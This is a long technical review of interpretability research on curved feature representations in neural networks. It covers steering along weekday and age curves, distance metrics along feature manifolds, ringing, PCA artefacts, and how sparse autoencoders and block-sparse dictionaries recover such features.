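Single directions can explain much of the steering evidence if each value has its own feature. Steering in a straight line from Tuesday to Friday would then lower the Tuesday feature and raise the Friday feature, while the Wednesday and Thursday features stay off. The answer should therefore jump from Tuesday to Friday, much as it did in Llama. If the model instead determined the day from the angle on a flat circle, the answer should pass quickly through Wednesday and then Thursday.

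On this reading, following the curve means making several one-dimensional changes in sequence, in which Tuesday falls as Wednesday rises, then Wednesday falls as Thursday rises. The ring of dates that Peng and colleagues rebuilt from twelve month features can be read in the same way. Moving around the ring changes the twelve intensities in turn, while cutting across it blends combinations of intensities that never occur together. The same ambiguity arose when Gurnee and colleagues changed Haiku's character count.

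The orderly outputs along the curve are also less surprising than they look, because Wurgaft and colleagues drew the curve exactly through the average activation for each value. A path from Tuesday to Friday therefore passes through the average activations for Wednesday and Thursday, where Llama should give those answers whatever the geometry. Straight lines joining consecutive averages would pass through the same points, and the unsmoothed route between personas did fairly well.

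The measure of natural outputs is also biased against the account with separate features. If a model with separate features is halfway from Tuesday to Friday, giving each day a probability of one half is a sensible answer. The measure counts that answer as a departure of about 0.35 because no point on the output curve resembles it. For weekdays, straight steering has a total departure of 0.93 over 50 steps, less than three such answers would produce, so the straight path gave natural answers most of the way and then switched. For ages, the total is 13.49, which is too large for a brief switch, so the outputs were unusual along much of the path.

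The unrelated tokens are harder for the defender to explain. If features combine freely, half of Tuesday plus half of Friday should produce only those two days. The defender can reply that the two answers never occur together at full strength, so the later layers were never trained to handle the blend. That is plausible, but it means that predicting the effect of an intervention requires knowing both the features and which combinations of them the model can handle, and the curve provides the latter.

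One could test the two accounts by leaving out some values. For example, one could draw the curve through Llama's average activations for ages 20, 25, 30 and so on, then steer to the points where 22 and 23 should be. If every age had its own unrelated direction, the curve would not predict the directions for 22 and 23, and Llama should answer 20 or 25. If Llama answered 22 and 23, that would rule out a separate, unrelated direction for each age, but not a smaller number of features with broad, overlapping ranges, like the ten for Haiku's character count. Sarfati and colleagues did something similar when they built one probe from its two neighbours.

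## What sets the shape of the curve and what distance along it means

To work out where ages 22 and 23 should lie from the directions for 20 and 25, it isn't enough for the ages to be in order. The angles between directions also have to reflect how far apart the values are. The continuous correspondence hypothesis doesn't require this. A network could crowd the ages from 20 to 24 together and leave a wide gap before 25, because stretching a curve doesn't change its topology. Modell and colleagues therefore add a second hypothesis. For any two values that are close enough together,

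cosine similarity of φ(z) and φ(z′) = g(d²)

Here φ(z) is the unit vector for the value z, d is the distance between z and z′, and g is a smooth function with a negative slope at zero. The same g has to apply along the whole curve, so the directions for 3 and 4 March must be as similar to each other as those for 3 and 4 August.

### From similarity to length

The straight line between the tips of two unit vectors is a chord. Its squared length is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so

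chord² = 2 − 2g(d²)

A vector has a similarity of 1 with itself, which means that g(0) = 1. When d is small, g(d²) is close to 1 + g′(0)d², where g′(0) is the slope of g at zero. Therefore

chord ≈ √(−2g′(0)) · d

with an error of at most a constant times d². Now divide a path of length L between two values into n equal steps. Each chord is off by at most a constant times (L/n)², so all n together are off by at most a constant times L²/n, which shrinks to zero as the steps get finer. The length along the curve is therefore exactly √(−2g′(0)) times the length of the path between the values. Up to a choice of unit, one can measure how far apart two values are by walking along the curve, without knowing anything else about g.

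A flat circle of radius one gives an easy check. If d is the angle in radians, the similarity is cos d, which is close to 1 − d²/2 for small angles. The slope g′(0) is then −1/2 and the factor is 1, which is correct because arc length on this circle equals the angle.

The theorem also covers loops that bend, such as one that gives equal weight to a circle that goes round once a year and one that goes round twice. The similarity at angle d is then (cos d + cos 2d)/2, and the factor is √2.5, or about 1.58, so the loop is 58% longer than the flat circle. The extra length is spread evenly over the days, so distance along the loop still measures time. Straight-line distance doesn't, because the similarity falls to −0.56 at about 104 degrees and then climbs back to 0 at 180 degrees. A date half a year away is therefore closer in a straight line than one three and a half months away. This is why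 Modell and colleagues require the relation between similarity and distance to hold only for nearby values.

### Dates, colours and years

Modell and colleagues tested the hypothesis on the dates, colours and years they had used to test the topology. They plotted cosine similarity against squared distance, and compared distances between values with the lengths of the shortest routes along the curve. They traced those routes through links between nearest neighbours, as they had when checking the order of the years.

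| Feature | Assumed distance | Fit with distance along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Days apart around the year | Pearson correlation of 0.97 |
| Colours | Angle on the colour wheel | Weak support |
| Years | Number of years apart | No regular linear relationship |
| Years | Difference in log(2019 − year) | Pearson correlation of 0.99 |

The 2019 in the last row is the year OpenAI released GPT-2, the model that produced the year activations. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is 5.8 times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. That is plausible for a model trained on web text, which probably contains more information about how recent years differ.

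Modell and colleagues adopted the logarithmic scale after the ordinary one failed. For a feature that runs along a single curve, some scale always fits perfectly, because one can define each value's position on the scale as its distance along the curve. The theorem is therefore testable only if the scale is chosen independently of the curve. The formula log(2019 − year) is better than an arbitrary scale because it is simple and its one constant comes from the model's release date.

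A wrong scale can also get a high correlation. Across all pairs of years from 1900 to 1999, distances on the ordinary and logarithmic scales have a correlation of about 0.93, so the ordinary scale would score about 0.93 even if the logarithmic scale were exactly right. The 0.97 for dates is therefore compatible with a fair amount of stretching, and the main evidence against the ordinary scale for years is the plot, where distances between recent years were visibly too long.

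A newer model would provide a better test. If the scale depends on how long ago a year was, then in a model released in 2026 the step from 1998 to 1999 should be 4.6 times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901, and researchers could calculate that ratio before looking at the activations. Another safeguard is to choose the candidate distance functions in advance, as Tiblias and colleagues did with seven, two of them logarithmic.

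In the tests on dates and colours, the fit was plausible only after Modell and colleagues projected the embeddings onto their first few principal components. They doubt that the discarded components were mostly noise, the usual justification for this step, because those components often had clear structure. They suggest that similarity in meaning is much richer than a simple distance. For example, "3rd March" shares a numeral with "3rd April", and Christmas Day and New Year's Day are both holidays. The date results therefore show that a few dimensions of the embedding follow the calendar. For the years, they skipped the projection because the SAE had already reduced the activations to a few dimensions. They add that researchers often have to remove links between points by hand, since one false shortcut across the curve can shorten many routes.

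*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) raises the more basic objection that cosine similarity depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose someone stretches the plane of a circle threefold along one axis and adjusts the next layer's weights to compensate. The network still computes the same thing, but the angle between neighbouring directions is now nine times as large near one axis as near the other. Distance along the curve would then depend on an arbitrary choice between equivalent ways of writing the network.

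The objection is weaker for language models that rescale each activation to a standard length between layers. Because this rescaling depends on length, the next layer's weights can undo a rotation but generally not a stretch.

### Ringing

Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count also shows similarity that falls, turns negative and then recovers. Each of Gurnee and colleagues' 150 probes responded most at its own count and less at counts further away, but its response rose again at even greater distances. Cosine similarities followed the same pattern, whether measured between the average activations for different counts, between the probes or between the dictionary directions. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing, after the ripples next to a sharp peak in signal processing.

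They explain it with a simplified case. Suppose a network needs 150 unit vectors arranged in a circle, each similar to its close neighbours and orthogonal to all the others. With 150 dimensions this is easy. Write the similarities in a 150 × 150 matrix, and let C(m) be the similarity between vectors m places apart. Every row of the matrix is the row above shifted by one place, and multiplying such a matrix by a wave returns the same wave, rescaled:

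Σⱼ C(i − j) cos(kj) = λₖ cos(ki), where λₖ = Σₘ C(m) cos(km)

The sine terms cancel because C is the same in both directions. The matrix's eigenvectors are therefore waves, and the best approximation in a few dimensions keeps the waves with the largest λ.

Gurnee and colleagues kept five. For a similarity that is high only near zero, these are a constant, a sine and cosine pair that goes round once and a pair that goes round twice. If the neighbourhood is narrow, all five have nearly equal weight, and the similarity at angle δ becomes

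(1 + 2cos δ + 2cos 2δ)/5

This is 1 for a vector with itself, 0 for vectors 30 places apart, −0.25 at 44 places, 0 again at 60, and 0.2 on the opposite side of the circle. The original matrix had zeros at all four of those distances. Five slow waves can't add up to a narrow peak on a flat background, so the background ripples. The circle also ripples in a plot of the first three dimensions.

To check that a network could arrive at this shape gradually, Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 particles on a sphere in six dimensions. Each particle was attracted to its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled by the rest.

 

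The particles settled into a rippled curve, and the similarity between two particles oscillated twice as the distance between them along the curve grew. Narrowing the zone of attraction or adding dimensions made the curve bend more. In three dimensions, the result looked like the seam of a baseball, as do the three-dimensional plots of colours, dates and years in Modell and colleagues' paper. The simulation contains no text and no task, so we can infer from this shape only that many ordered values share a few dimensions, not anything particular about how a model treats hue.

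An earlier toy model by Chris Olah and Josh Batson, in Anthropic's notes from May 2023, had already made the width of the neighbourhood the main variable. They gave a small autoencoder a large number of features spaced evenly around a circle. Each data point had a random angle θ and an intensity m, and the feature at angle φ had the activity

m·cos((φ − θ)/ℓ)

if φ was within πℓ/2 of θ, and zero otherwise. With ℓ = 1, a data point activates half the circle, and with ℓ = 0.1 it activates only features within 9 degrees. They then varied ℓ to see how the network arranged the features. This was where they saw hints of a circle breaking into discrete pieces, though they warned that the pieces at the smallest ℓ might come from a failure of training. In a later comment that Modell and colleagues quote, they suspected that networks bend curves more than topology requires "in order to achieve a given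 distance metric".

### Circles from word counts

Gurnee and colleagues assume that neighbouring values should be similar. Karkada and colleagues derive that similarity from the training text. They start with how often two words i and j occur near each other, and assume that for words such as the months

Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ · C(distance between i and j)

Here Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding the two words together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate probabilities. July and August then occur together more often than they would by chance, by the same factor as January and February. Karkada and colleagues found that this holds well for months and historical years in real text, and that C falls off roughly exponentially.

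Word embedding models learn only from such pairs. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had shown that these models in effect compute the leading eigenvectors of a matrix close to log(Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ), and scale each by the square root of its eigenvalue. For the months, every row of that matrix is again a shifted copy of the one above, so the eigenvectors are waves. Up to a constant factor, the embedding of the month at angle x is

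(√λ₁ cos x, √λ₁ sin x, √λ₂ cos 2x, √λ₂ sin 2x, …)

The first pair of eigenvectors gives a circle, and later pairs add ripples to it. With an exponential C, the eigenvalues shrink as the frequency of the waves increases, so a two-dimensional plot shows a plain circle. The second pair, which goes round the circle twice, should have between about a quarter and all of the variance of the first. Researchers had measured 44% in word embeddings for the months of the year, which falls in that range.

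A sequence of years has two ends, so its waves don't complete a whole number of turns and the curve stays open. Karkada and colleagues predicted that plotting any two components against each other would give a Lissajous figure, the path of a point that swings in two directions at different rates. They found these figures in embeddings of years learned from Wikipedia.

The waves also explain why linear probes do so well on curved features. A probe can add up sines of increasing frequency to approximate a straight line. On a closed loop cut open at one point, the first sine-cosine pair gives an R² of 0.61 for position, and five pairs give 0.89. So a linear probe for the year should score high on a curve with many ripples.

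The exponential form conflicts with the second hypothesis of Modell and colleagues. It has a sharp point at zero, so similarity falls in proportion to d instead of d². The chord is then proportional to √d, and dividing a path into n steps gives a total length that grows with √n, without limit. The theorem applies only after the fast waves are removed, for instance by a projection onto the first few components. That may be a better reason for the projection than removing noise. The two papers also conflict over years, because if C depends only on the number of years between two dates, recent years cannot be further apart than earlier ones. The papers used different models and text, so both could be right about their own data.

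The months still formed a ring when Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between them, which they explain by the presence of other seasonal words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. If each seasonal word has its own peak in the year, any two of them co-occur at a rate that depends only on the time between their peaks. The eigenvalues this pattern produces grow with the number of seasonal words, so deleting the 144 entries between months from a table covering 25,000 words hardly changes them. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

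Prieto and colleagues give another reason for a network to keep such correlations rather than assign every word its own orthogonal direction. Training often penalises large weights. If 10,000 words each have a direction of length one, the squared weights add up to about 10,000, but for a projection onto 1,000 principal components they add up to only 1,000. The overlap between words can also be useful. In their autoencoder, the presence of "December" helped to rebuild "Christmas", while the contributions of all twelve months together nearly cancelled. In a smaller test with twelve artificial features correlated in a ring, a network with fewer than six dimensions arranged them in a circle. With six to ten dimensions it stored them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with twelve it made them orthogonal.

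Co-occurrence can't explain every circle. Networks trained to add numbers on a clock face also arrange the numbers in circles, even in Prieto and colleagues' version, where each pair of numbers appears only once and no two numbers are correlated. When they kept only the relevant sines and cosines, the network still got 94% of the sums right, and when they removed those, accuracy fell to 3%. Co-occurrence also can't explain Haiku's character count, because the count has no words that a co-occurrence table could include. Similarity between neighbours produces the same waves whether it comes from the text or from the task, so we can't tell from a rippled curve alone which one it came from.

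Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) propose in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* that bends can also arise because a domain such as states of water has to be easy to compare with several others, including temperature, and there may be no flat arrangement that suits them all. In Gemma 2 2B, they compared the differences between water words, such as "icy water" and "boiling water", with the differences between the matching Celsius temperatures. The two sets of differences had similar internal patterns, with a rank correlation of 0.62 against an average of 0.31 for shuffled labels, even though matching differences pointed in almost unrelated directions. This is good evidence that the two arrangements correspond, but not that the need for comparison bent either of them. If the training text orders both sets of words by temperature, co-occurrence alone could give them similar shapes.

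### Curves that PCA draws by itself

Smooth waves can also appear in a plot of data that contains no smooth curve. A LessWrong post, *the purposeful drunkard*, demonstrates this with random walks, in which each point is the previous point plus random noise. In 500 dimensions, successive steps are nearly at right angles, so the walk is very jagged. But a plot of its first two principal components shows a smooth arc that moves steadily from one side to the other as it dips and rises. The post warns about plots of training runs and of activations from layer to layer, but the warning applies equally to a plot of years.

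Neuroscientists have met the same problem. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* describes neurons that all follow one bell-shaped signal z(t), each with a small delay or head start τ. Neuron i then responds with

aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t) + …

The first term needs one dimension and each further term adds another, so PCA finds several wave-like components even though there was only one signal. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss a similar warning by Maxwell Shinn and point out that a method that optimises one statistical property of the data doesn't necessarily give the most intuitive explanation.

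Some of the evidence for curved features therefore looks weaker. In a long random walk, the principal components have variances in the ratio 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, so the first six hold about 91% of the total. That is not much less than the 95% that six components held in Haiku's average activations for the 150 counts. A random walk would also do well on Modell and colleagues' comparison of routes, because its steps all have about the same length. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) also warns that the average activations for each value can lie near a line even if the activations for individual tokens don't.

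Other findings are much harder to explain this way. Ordering alone would not spread out recent years, so the uneven spacing in GPT-2 probably reflects something the model learned. 31 December also lies next to 1 January, whereas a random walk doesn't return to its starting point. Ringing appears in the cosine similarities even before PCA. Haiku's similarities fall below zero and then become positive again at longer distances. In a high-dimensional random walk with its average subtracted, they can rise slightly after falling below zero, but they stay negative. In Karkada and colleagues' theory of word embeddings, training itself keeps only the leading waves, so the truncation in the plot is already present in the model.

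Evidence that doesn't depend on a plot supports the same conclusion. *Persistent homology* detects loops using the distances between points, and *Context Is King* (2026) used it to confirm rings that a prompt had imposed on a set of concepts. Across eight models, those with a clearer ring tended to be better at naming neighbours on it, with a rank correlation of 0.83, though larger models did better on both. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations along the curves for colour and temperature and found that the model's descriptions changed smoothly. The most direct evidence about the shape comes from the search by Wurgaft and colleagues, which worked backwards from Llama's outputs and recovered much of the bend without using the curve between the two ends.

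One-dimensional features could still be the source of the ripples. The ten dictionary features for Haiku's character count rise and fall one after another, much like the shifted bell curves in the neuroscience example, and PCA would turn them into waves too.

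## What sparse autoencoders recover from a curved feature

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a dictionary of single directions, so it needs several to describe a curve. We therefore can't tell from the ten SAE features for Haiku's character count whether the model has ten features or one. Interpreting such a result requires knowing what an SAE returns when the feature is curved. Bhalla and colleagues worked this out in theory, then examined artificial data and Llama 3.1 8B.

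### Capture, shattering and dilution

If hues lie on a circle in a plane, an SAE could learn two perpendicular directions and use both as coordinates for every hue. This reconstructs the circle exactly but needs two active directions per hue. Alternatively, it could learn many directions spread around the circle and use only the one nearest each hue. This needs only one active direction per hue but introduces some error. With n evenly spaced directions, the average squared error is about π²/(3n²) of the squared radius, or 5% for eight directions and 1.3% for sixteen.

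Bhalla and colleagues call the first arrangement capture. An SAE captures a manifold M to precision ε if it has one fixed group of at most k directions such that

‖x − Σᵢ zᵢ(x)Dᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every point x on M

The sum runs over the group, where Dᵢ is a direction and zᵢ(x) is its intensity. k is the dimension of the flat subspace that the manifold spans. It is 2 for a circle and 3 for a helix, although both curves are one-dimensional.

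The second arrangement is tiling, which has two forms. In shattering, each direction fires for its own narrow range of values, and directions rarely fire together. In dilution, several partly redundant directions fire at each point, and the set of active directions changes gradually along the manifold.

| | Capture | Shattering | Dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions used for the whole manifold | k | Many more than k | Many more than k |
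| Directions active at one point | All of them | One or very few | Several, partly redundant |
| Which directions fire together | All | Hardly any | Those that share a region |

Haiku's ten count features fall somewhere between the last two columns, since two neighbours are active at most counts.

Bhalla and colleagues also prove a theorem about when capture happens. It has four conditions:

1. The manifold lies in a flat subspace of k dimensions.
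2. The dictionary contains k directions that span this subspace.
3. No two directions in the dictionary have a cosine similarity above μ in absolute value, where μ < 1/(2k − 1).
4. The SAE rebuilds every point on the manifold with an error of at most λ.

An idealised decoder using the same dictionary then captures the manifold with an error of at most a constant times λ. At each step, this decoder picks the direction with the largest dot product with what remains to be explained. The third condition ensures that it never picks a direction outside the group of k. The limit on μ is 1/3 for a circle, 1/5 for a helix and 1/11 for a six-dimensional subspace.

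The theorem's third condition already rules out tiling, which makes the theorem weaker than it sounds. If a dictionary has three directions in the plane of a circle, at least two of them lie on lines at most 60 degrees apart, so their similarity is at least 0.5 in absolute value, well above 1/3. The same happens in any subspace of two or more dimensions once the dictionary has more than k directions in it. The theorem therefore describes how a dictionary with exactly the right directions would behave, but doesn't establish whether training produces one. Real SAEs also compute all intensities in one step, and most don't allow the negative intensities needed to represent a whole circle with two directions.

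### Known manifolds in 128 dimensions

To see what training produces, Bhalla and colleagues built 48 manifolds of known shape, six each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They placed each at random in a 128-dimensional space and made every data point the sum of points on four of them. They then trained SAEs with 512 directions on two million of these sums, varying the number of directions that could be active at once from 3 to 25.

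For each manifold, they picked the few directions that best matched it, switched off the others, and measured how much of the manifold's contribution the SAE still rebuilt. This score was highest when about four directions could be active. When fewer could be active, unrelated manifolds shared directions. When many more could be active, redundant directions fired at every point and the manifolds became diluted.

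The peak at four active directions is odd, given the definition of capture. The eight shapes span 2.6 dimensions on average, so capturing all four manifolds in a data point takes ten or eleven active directions. With only four, the SAE has one per manifold. Another measure of organisation, how clearly the directions form groups that each belong to one manifold, was highest with roughly 8 to 16 active, which is closer to what the definition implies. The benchmark is also easy in one respect, because its 48 subspaces have 126 dimensions in total and would fit into the space without superposition.

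### Years, days and colours in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs on activations from layer 19 of Llama, using 500 million tokens of general text and dictionaries of 32,768 or 65,536 directions. They analysed only the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. On the curves for ages, colours, dates and similar features, the explained variance kept rising well past k selected directions. None of the designs achieved compact capture, and the paper places current SAEs in the dilution regime.

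The paper plots how strongly each feature fires at each position on a curve, which neuroscientists call a tuning curve when they plot it for cells that respond to, say, one orientation of an edge. On the curve for years, most SAEs had some features for the last digit, which fired once every ten years, and others for the decade. Bhalla and colleagues count this as tiling, but a feature for years ending in 3 fires at regular intervals along the timeline rather than in one patch. If the years form a helix with one turn per decade, the feature covers a stripe running up its side. Digit and decade are also nearly independent over two centuries, so the year may be separable, in the terms of Engels and colleagues, into two simpler features.

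For weekdays, the researchers sampled points throughout the space around the curve and marked which feature was strongest at each. Every day had its own region, but the borders depended on the SAE's design, so at least part of the pattern comes from the SAE. A design that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features divided the space by angle, while one that penalises total intensity divided it along straight lines.

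Different SAEs learned directions that matched only weakly, but their activity on points from one of the known curves matched closely. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the shapes are stable but the individual features are not. The match in activity is less informative than it looks, because any SAE that reconstructs the activations well has to encode position on the curve somehow.

### Grouping features by when they fire

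If an SAE spreads a curve over many features, someone has to work out which ones belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped directions by cosine similarity, which can miss a manifold. Two directions that capture a circle may be orthogonal, with a similarity of zero. Five directions that tile the circle evenly have a similarity of only 0.31 between neighbours, below the 0.5 cutoff that Engels and colleagues used for Mistral.

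Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which features fire on the same inputs. They set sᵢ to 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't, then fit an Ising model, which physicists first used for magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The first sum runs over all pairs of features. The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i fires in general. Given the state of all the other features, the coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if features i and j tend to fire together, negative if they tend to exclude each other, and zero if they are independent. The coupling is better than plain correlation because it takes the other features into account. For example, features for goalkeepers and referees may fire together only because both accompany football. If the dictionary has a feature for football, their coupling can be close to zero even though they are correlated.

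The method groups features by the size of their coupling, regardless of sign, because directions that capture a manifold fire together, while those that shatter it fire on different inputs. Finally, it checks each group's activity for low-dimensional structure.

In a test with nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature, the Ising couplings separated the groups clearly, but cosine similarity did not. A simpler measure, the probability that one feature fires given that another does, worked about as well as the couplings. Without labels, the Ising method then found groups for temperature, colour and political bias in one of the Llama SAEs. It also found a group that nobody had been looking for, which tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

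Strong negative couplings don't show that a feature is curved, though, because discrete categories such as dog breeds exclude each other as reliably as hues do. The method is also weakest under dilution, where positive and negative couplings mix and the groups become less distinct. Bhalla and colleagues say current SAEs are in this regime. They call this kind of analysis a workaround until someone builds a tool that looks for shapes directly.

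### Dictionaries of small subspaces

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, changed the dictionary itself. In their block-sparse featurizer, each entry is a block of b directions, and an activation is approximately

x ≈ z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + z₃D₃ + …

Here each D is a block and each z is a vector of b coordinates, which may be negative. For every input, the basic version keeps the k blocks with the longest z and sets z to zero for the rest. The length of z gives the feature's intensity, and the position of z within the block gives the value. With b = 1, this is an SAE that allows negative intensities.

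The design follows from a simple assumption about features. Suppose each is absent with some fixed probability and otherwise equally likely to be anywhere in a ball inside its own subspace. The most probable code for an activation then minimises

½‖x − zD‖² + λ · (number of active blocks)

The penalty λ on a block is the same however many coordinates the block uses. An SAE's penalty instead grows with each active direction, so describing a hue by two coordinates incurs twice the penalty of using the nearest tile. Fel and colleagues therefore expect tiling when the penalty doesn't match the feature. Their own assumption doesn't include a curve either. A block can find the plane of a colour circle, but one still has to plot the points in that plane to discover the circle.

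In a test on artificial activations, each the sum of four features from a set of 128, half of them curved, a single block recovered its feature with an average R² of 0.93 to 0.97, compared with 0.53 for an SAE. Giving features more dimensions was not enough on its own. An existing method that assigns each activation to one region scored 0.38, because a sum of four features doesn't lie in the region of any one of them. When Fel and colleagues added that method's subspaces together instead of choosing one, the score rose to 0.88.

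The true features in real activations are unknown, so Fel and colleagues compared how many bits it takes to describe an activation to a given accuracy using blocks of different sizes. Blocks save bits because naming a block names all its directions. Picking 16 three-direction blocks out of 4,096 takes about 148 bits, while picking the same number of directions individually, 48 out of 12,288, takes about 449. For DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions with one version of the featurizer. With another version, the best size was between one and three, so single directions sometimes did as well. When Fel and colleagues allowed 16 dimensions per block, the average block used about three.

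Fel and colleagues also returned to the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Each neuron and SAE feature responds to a narrow range of orientations, but one 16-dimensional block was active for all of them. As the orientation turned through a full circle, 59% of the block's variation completed one cycle, 18% completed two and 12% completed three. Noise of the same size produced almost none of the faster cycles. They conclude that the neurons read from a single curve. But as with Haiku's count features, separate neurons with overlapping responses would produce the same cycles, so the result fits either description.

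One block in DINOv3 responds to sunlight. In renders of twelve 3D models with the sun at different heights and angles, the block's length followed the true brightness for every model. The match is convincing, but a single direction could also store brightness as length, so the example doesn't require a block. In SDXL, which generates images, moving around inside a block for pretzels changed the kind of pretzel in the picture.

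Nearly all of this evidence comes from vision. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would fit language or video badly, and argue that features that are hierarchical or develop over time need other kinds of dictionary.

### Split and merged blocks

In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) independently tested the method on similar artificial data, also with 128 features and four active at a time. They also trained an SAE with the same number of parameters and tried two ways of grouping its directions afterward. In the second dataset, some features tended to occur together.

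| Method | R², independent features | R², correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, grouped by principal components | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The blocks perform better, though by a smaller margin than in the original paper, which reported each method at its best settings. Grouping makes up much of the difference when features are independent, but less when they aren't, because it then groups features that occur together as if they were parts of one manifold.

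Blocks also split features. Across ten training runs with different random seeds, most features needed one or two blocks, and the features that needed two changed from run to run. The two blocks covered nearly orthogonal parts of the curve, rather than different stretches of it as tiles would, so only their sum had the right shape. Changing the number of blocks didn't help, and when Jerpelea and Ananthram doubled the number of active blocks to eight, every feature split. Their remedy, Tournament Top-K, stops two blocks with overlapping subspaces from being active for the same input, and eventually leaves one of them to represent the feature. On the correlated data, it raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90.

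The opposite error, merging separate features, may matter more for the dispute over single directions. A three-dimensional block sometimes absorbed up to three unrelated one-dimensional features. A block that uses three dimensions therefore may not represent a three-dimensional feature, and some of the average of three in DINOv3 could come from such mergers. The researchers tried four versions of the obvious solution, offering blocks of different sizes, and all four failed. Ordinary selection chose three-dimensional blocks too often because their vectors tend to be longer, and correcting for size made it choose one-dimensional blocks too often. In DINOv3 and CLIP, another vision model, most features were spread over several blocks, and the researchers had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect.

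### Blocks in robot models

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) applied blocks to models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. Curved features are plausible in these models because position and viewpoint vary continuously. The main comparison was between 21 active three-dimensional blocks and an SAE with 63 active directions, so both had 63 active coordinates. In a separate test of block size, larger blocks rebuilt the activations better when the number of active blocks stayed the same, but 16-dimensional blocks used only about 5.3 dimensions on average.

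The researchers told a robot to pick up one object and edited features to make it reach for another. They made the edit at the word for the object, at the image, or late in the model, where it encodes the target's position. The table shows how many features they had to edit and how large the effect was in new situations, relative to replacing the whole activation.

| Place of the edit | Blocks edited | Effect | SAE features edited | Effect |
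|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word for the object | 2.2 | 83.8% | 3.5 | 81.9% |
| Image | 20.4 | 84.6% | 36.3 | 97.3% |
| Target position | 1.0 | 99.7% | 1.0 | 98.2% |

Blocks needed fewer edits, but each edit changes three coordinates, so in the first two rows they altered more of the activation than the SAE did. For the image, the SAE's edits also carried over better. Blocks had their clearest advantage when a real robot had to put the other object in a basket. With block edits to the object's word, the robot succeeded in 93.3% of 60 trials, compared with 75.0% with SAE features.

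One block formed an X-shaped cloud that depended on how far the gripper was open and which side of it the camera patch showed. Exactly one SAE feature covered each side. The paper presents this as a single feature that the SAE split, but blocks merged separate features in the artificial data, so it could as easily be two features that the block joined.

### Two explanations of feature splitting

The same ambiguity affects feature splitting, where narrower features replace a broad one as the dictionary grows. On one reading, the broad feature was a piece of a curve, and a larger SAE cuts the curve more finely. Peng and colleagues read it as a sign that the dictionary is still too small to hold all the atoms. They expect splitting only at intermediate sizes and call it mesoscale splitting. The two readings make different predictions for larger dictionaries:

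| Measurement | A curve cut more finely | Too few directions for the atoms |
|---|---|---|
| A broad feature that disappeared | Stays away | Returns |
| Range of values per feature | Keeps narrowing | Stops narrowing |
| Similarity of neighbouring directions | Rises towards 1 | Falls |
| Features from different random seeds | Cut the curve in different places | Agree on the common atoms |

On the first reading, a larger SAE should still use some of its new directions for ordinary features. If n directions cover the circle of hues, with one active per hue, adding another lowers the average error by about 6.6/n³. Suppose colours occur in 1% of inputs, and the SAE could instead add an ordinary feature, equally strong when present, that occurs in one input in a million. The two additions reduce the error equally when n is about 40. If the next ordinary feature occurs in one input in a billion,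 n is about 400. As the SAE grows, the pieces of the circle get narrower without limit, but slowly, while the SAE keeps adding ordinary features. Finding that larger SAEs share many features with smaller ones therefore doesn't refute the idea that some features are curves.

The number of directions that can be active at once complicates the comparison. If an SAE can use two directions per hue, three directions are enough to rebuild a flat circle exactly, and splitting the circle further doesn't improve the reconstruction. Under both readings, then, splitting should decrease when more directions can be active, at least for flat circles. Peng and colleagues found that the temporary loss of the "a" feature vanished when they relaxed this limit, but that is weak evidence for either reading. In DINOv3, the advantage of blocks over single directions in rebuilding activations also shrank as dictionaries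 grew. Fel and colleagues attribute this to wide dictionaries covering a feature with several small pieces, but it would also happen if the larger dictionaries finally had room for all the atoms they needed.

The return of the "a" feature is the best evidence that features are atoms, but it doesn't involve a continuous value. The best evidence that dictionaries cut a feature into pieces comes from years, days and colours in Llama, where Bhalla and colleagues used only two dictionary sizes, one twice as large as the other. Nobody has yet tracked a feature with a known continuous value across many dictionary sizes.

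Peng and colleagues already have SAEs of nine sizes and could measure how wide a range of hues each colour feature covers. The inputs would have to specify hues more finely than colour names do, for instance with the hex codes that Bhalla and colleagues gave Llama. With names alone, the ranges would stop narrowing at one name per feature, whichever account is correct.

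## How much of what a model represents is curved

Researchers looked for curves in how models represent weekdays, character counts and release years because they expected to find them there. These examples show that curved features exist, but not that they are common. Broad searches have found fewer. Engels and colleagues recognised only a handful of circles among the thousands of SAE clusters they inspected. Most curved features found since then also represent quantities whose order or position researchers already knew.

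### A sphere of stars

In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) looked for a map of the night sky in seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They used 25 prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is", none of which mentions coordinates, and replaced X with 85 bright stars, the 88 official constellations and 15 galaxies, nebulae and clusters. They reduced the activations at the last token to eight principal components and fitted a linear function from these to the object's position on a unit sphere, leaving out one object at a time to test the fit.

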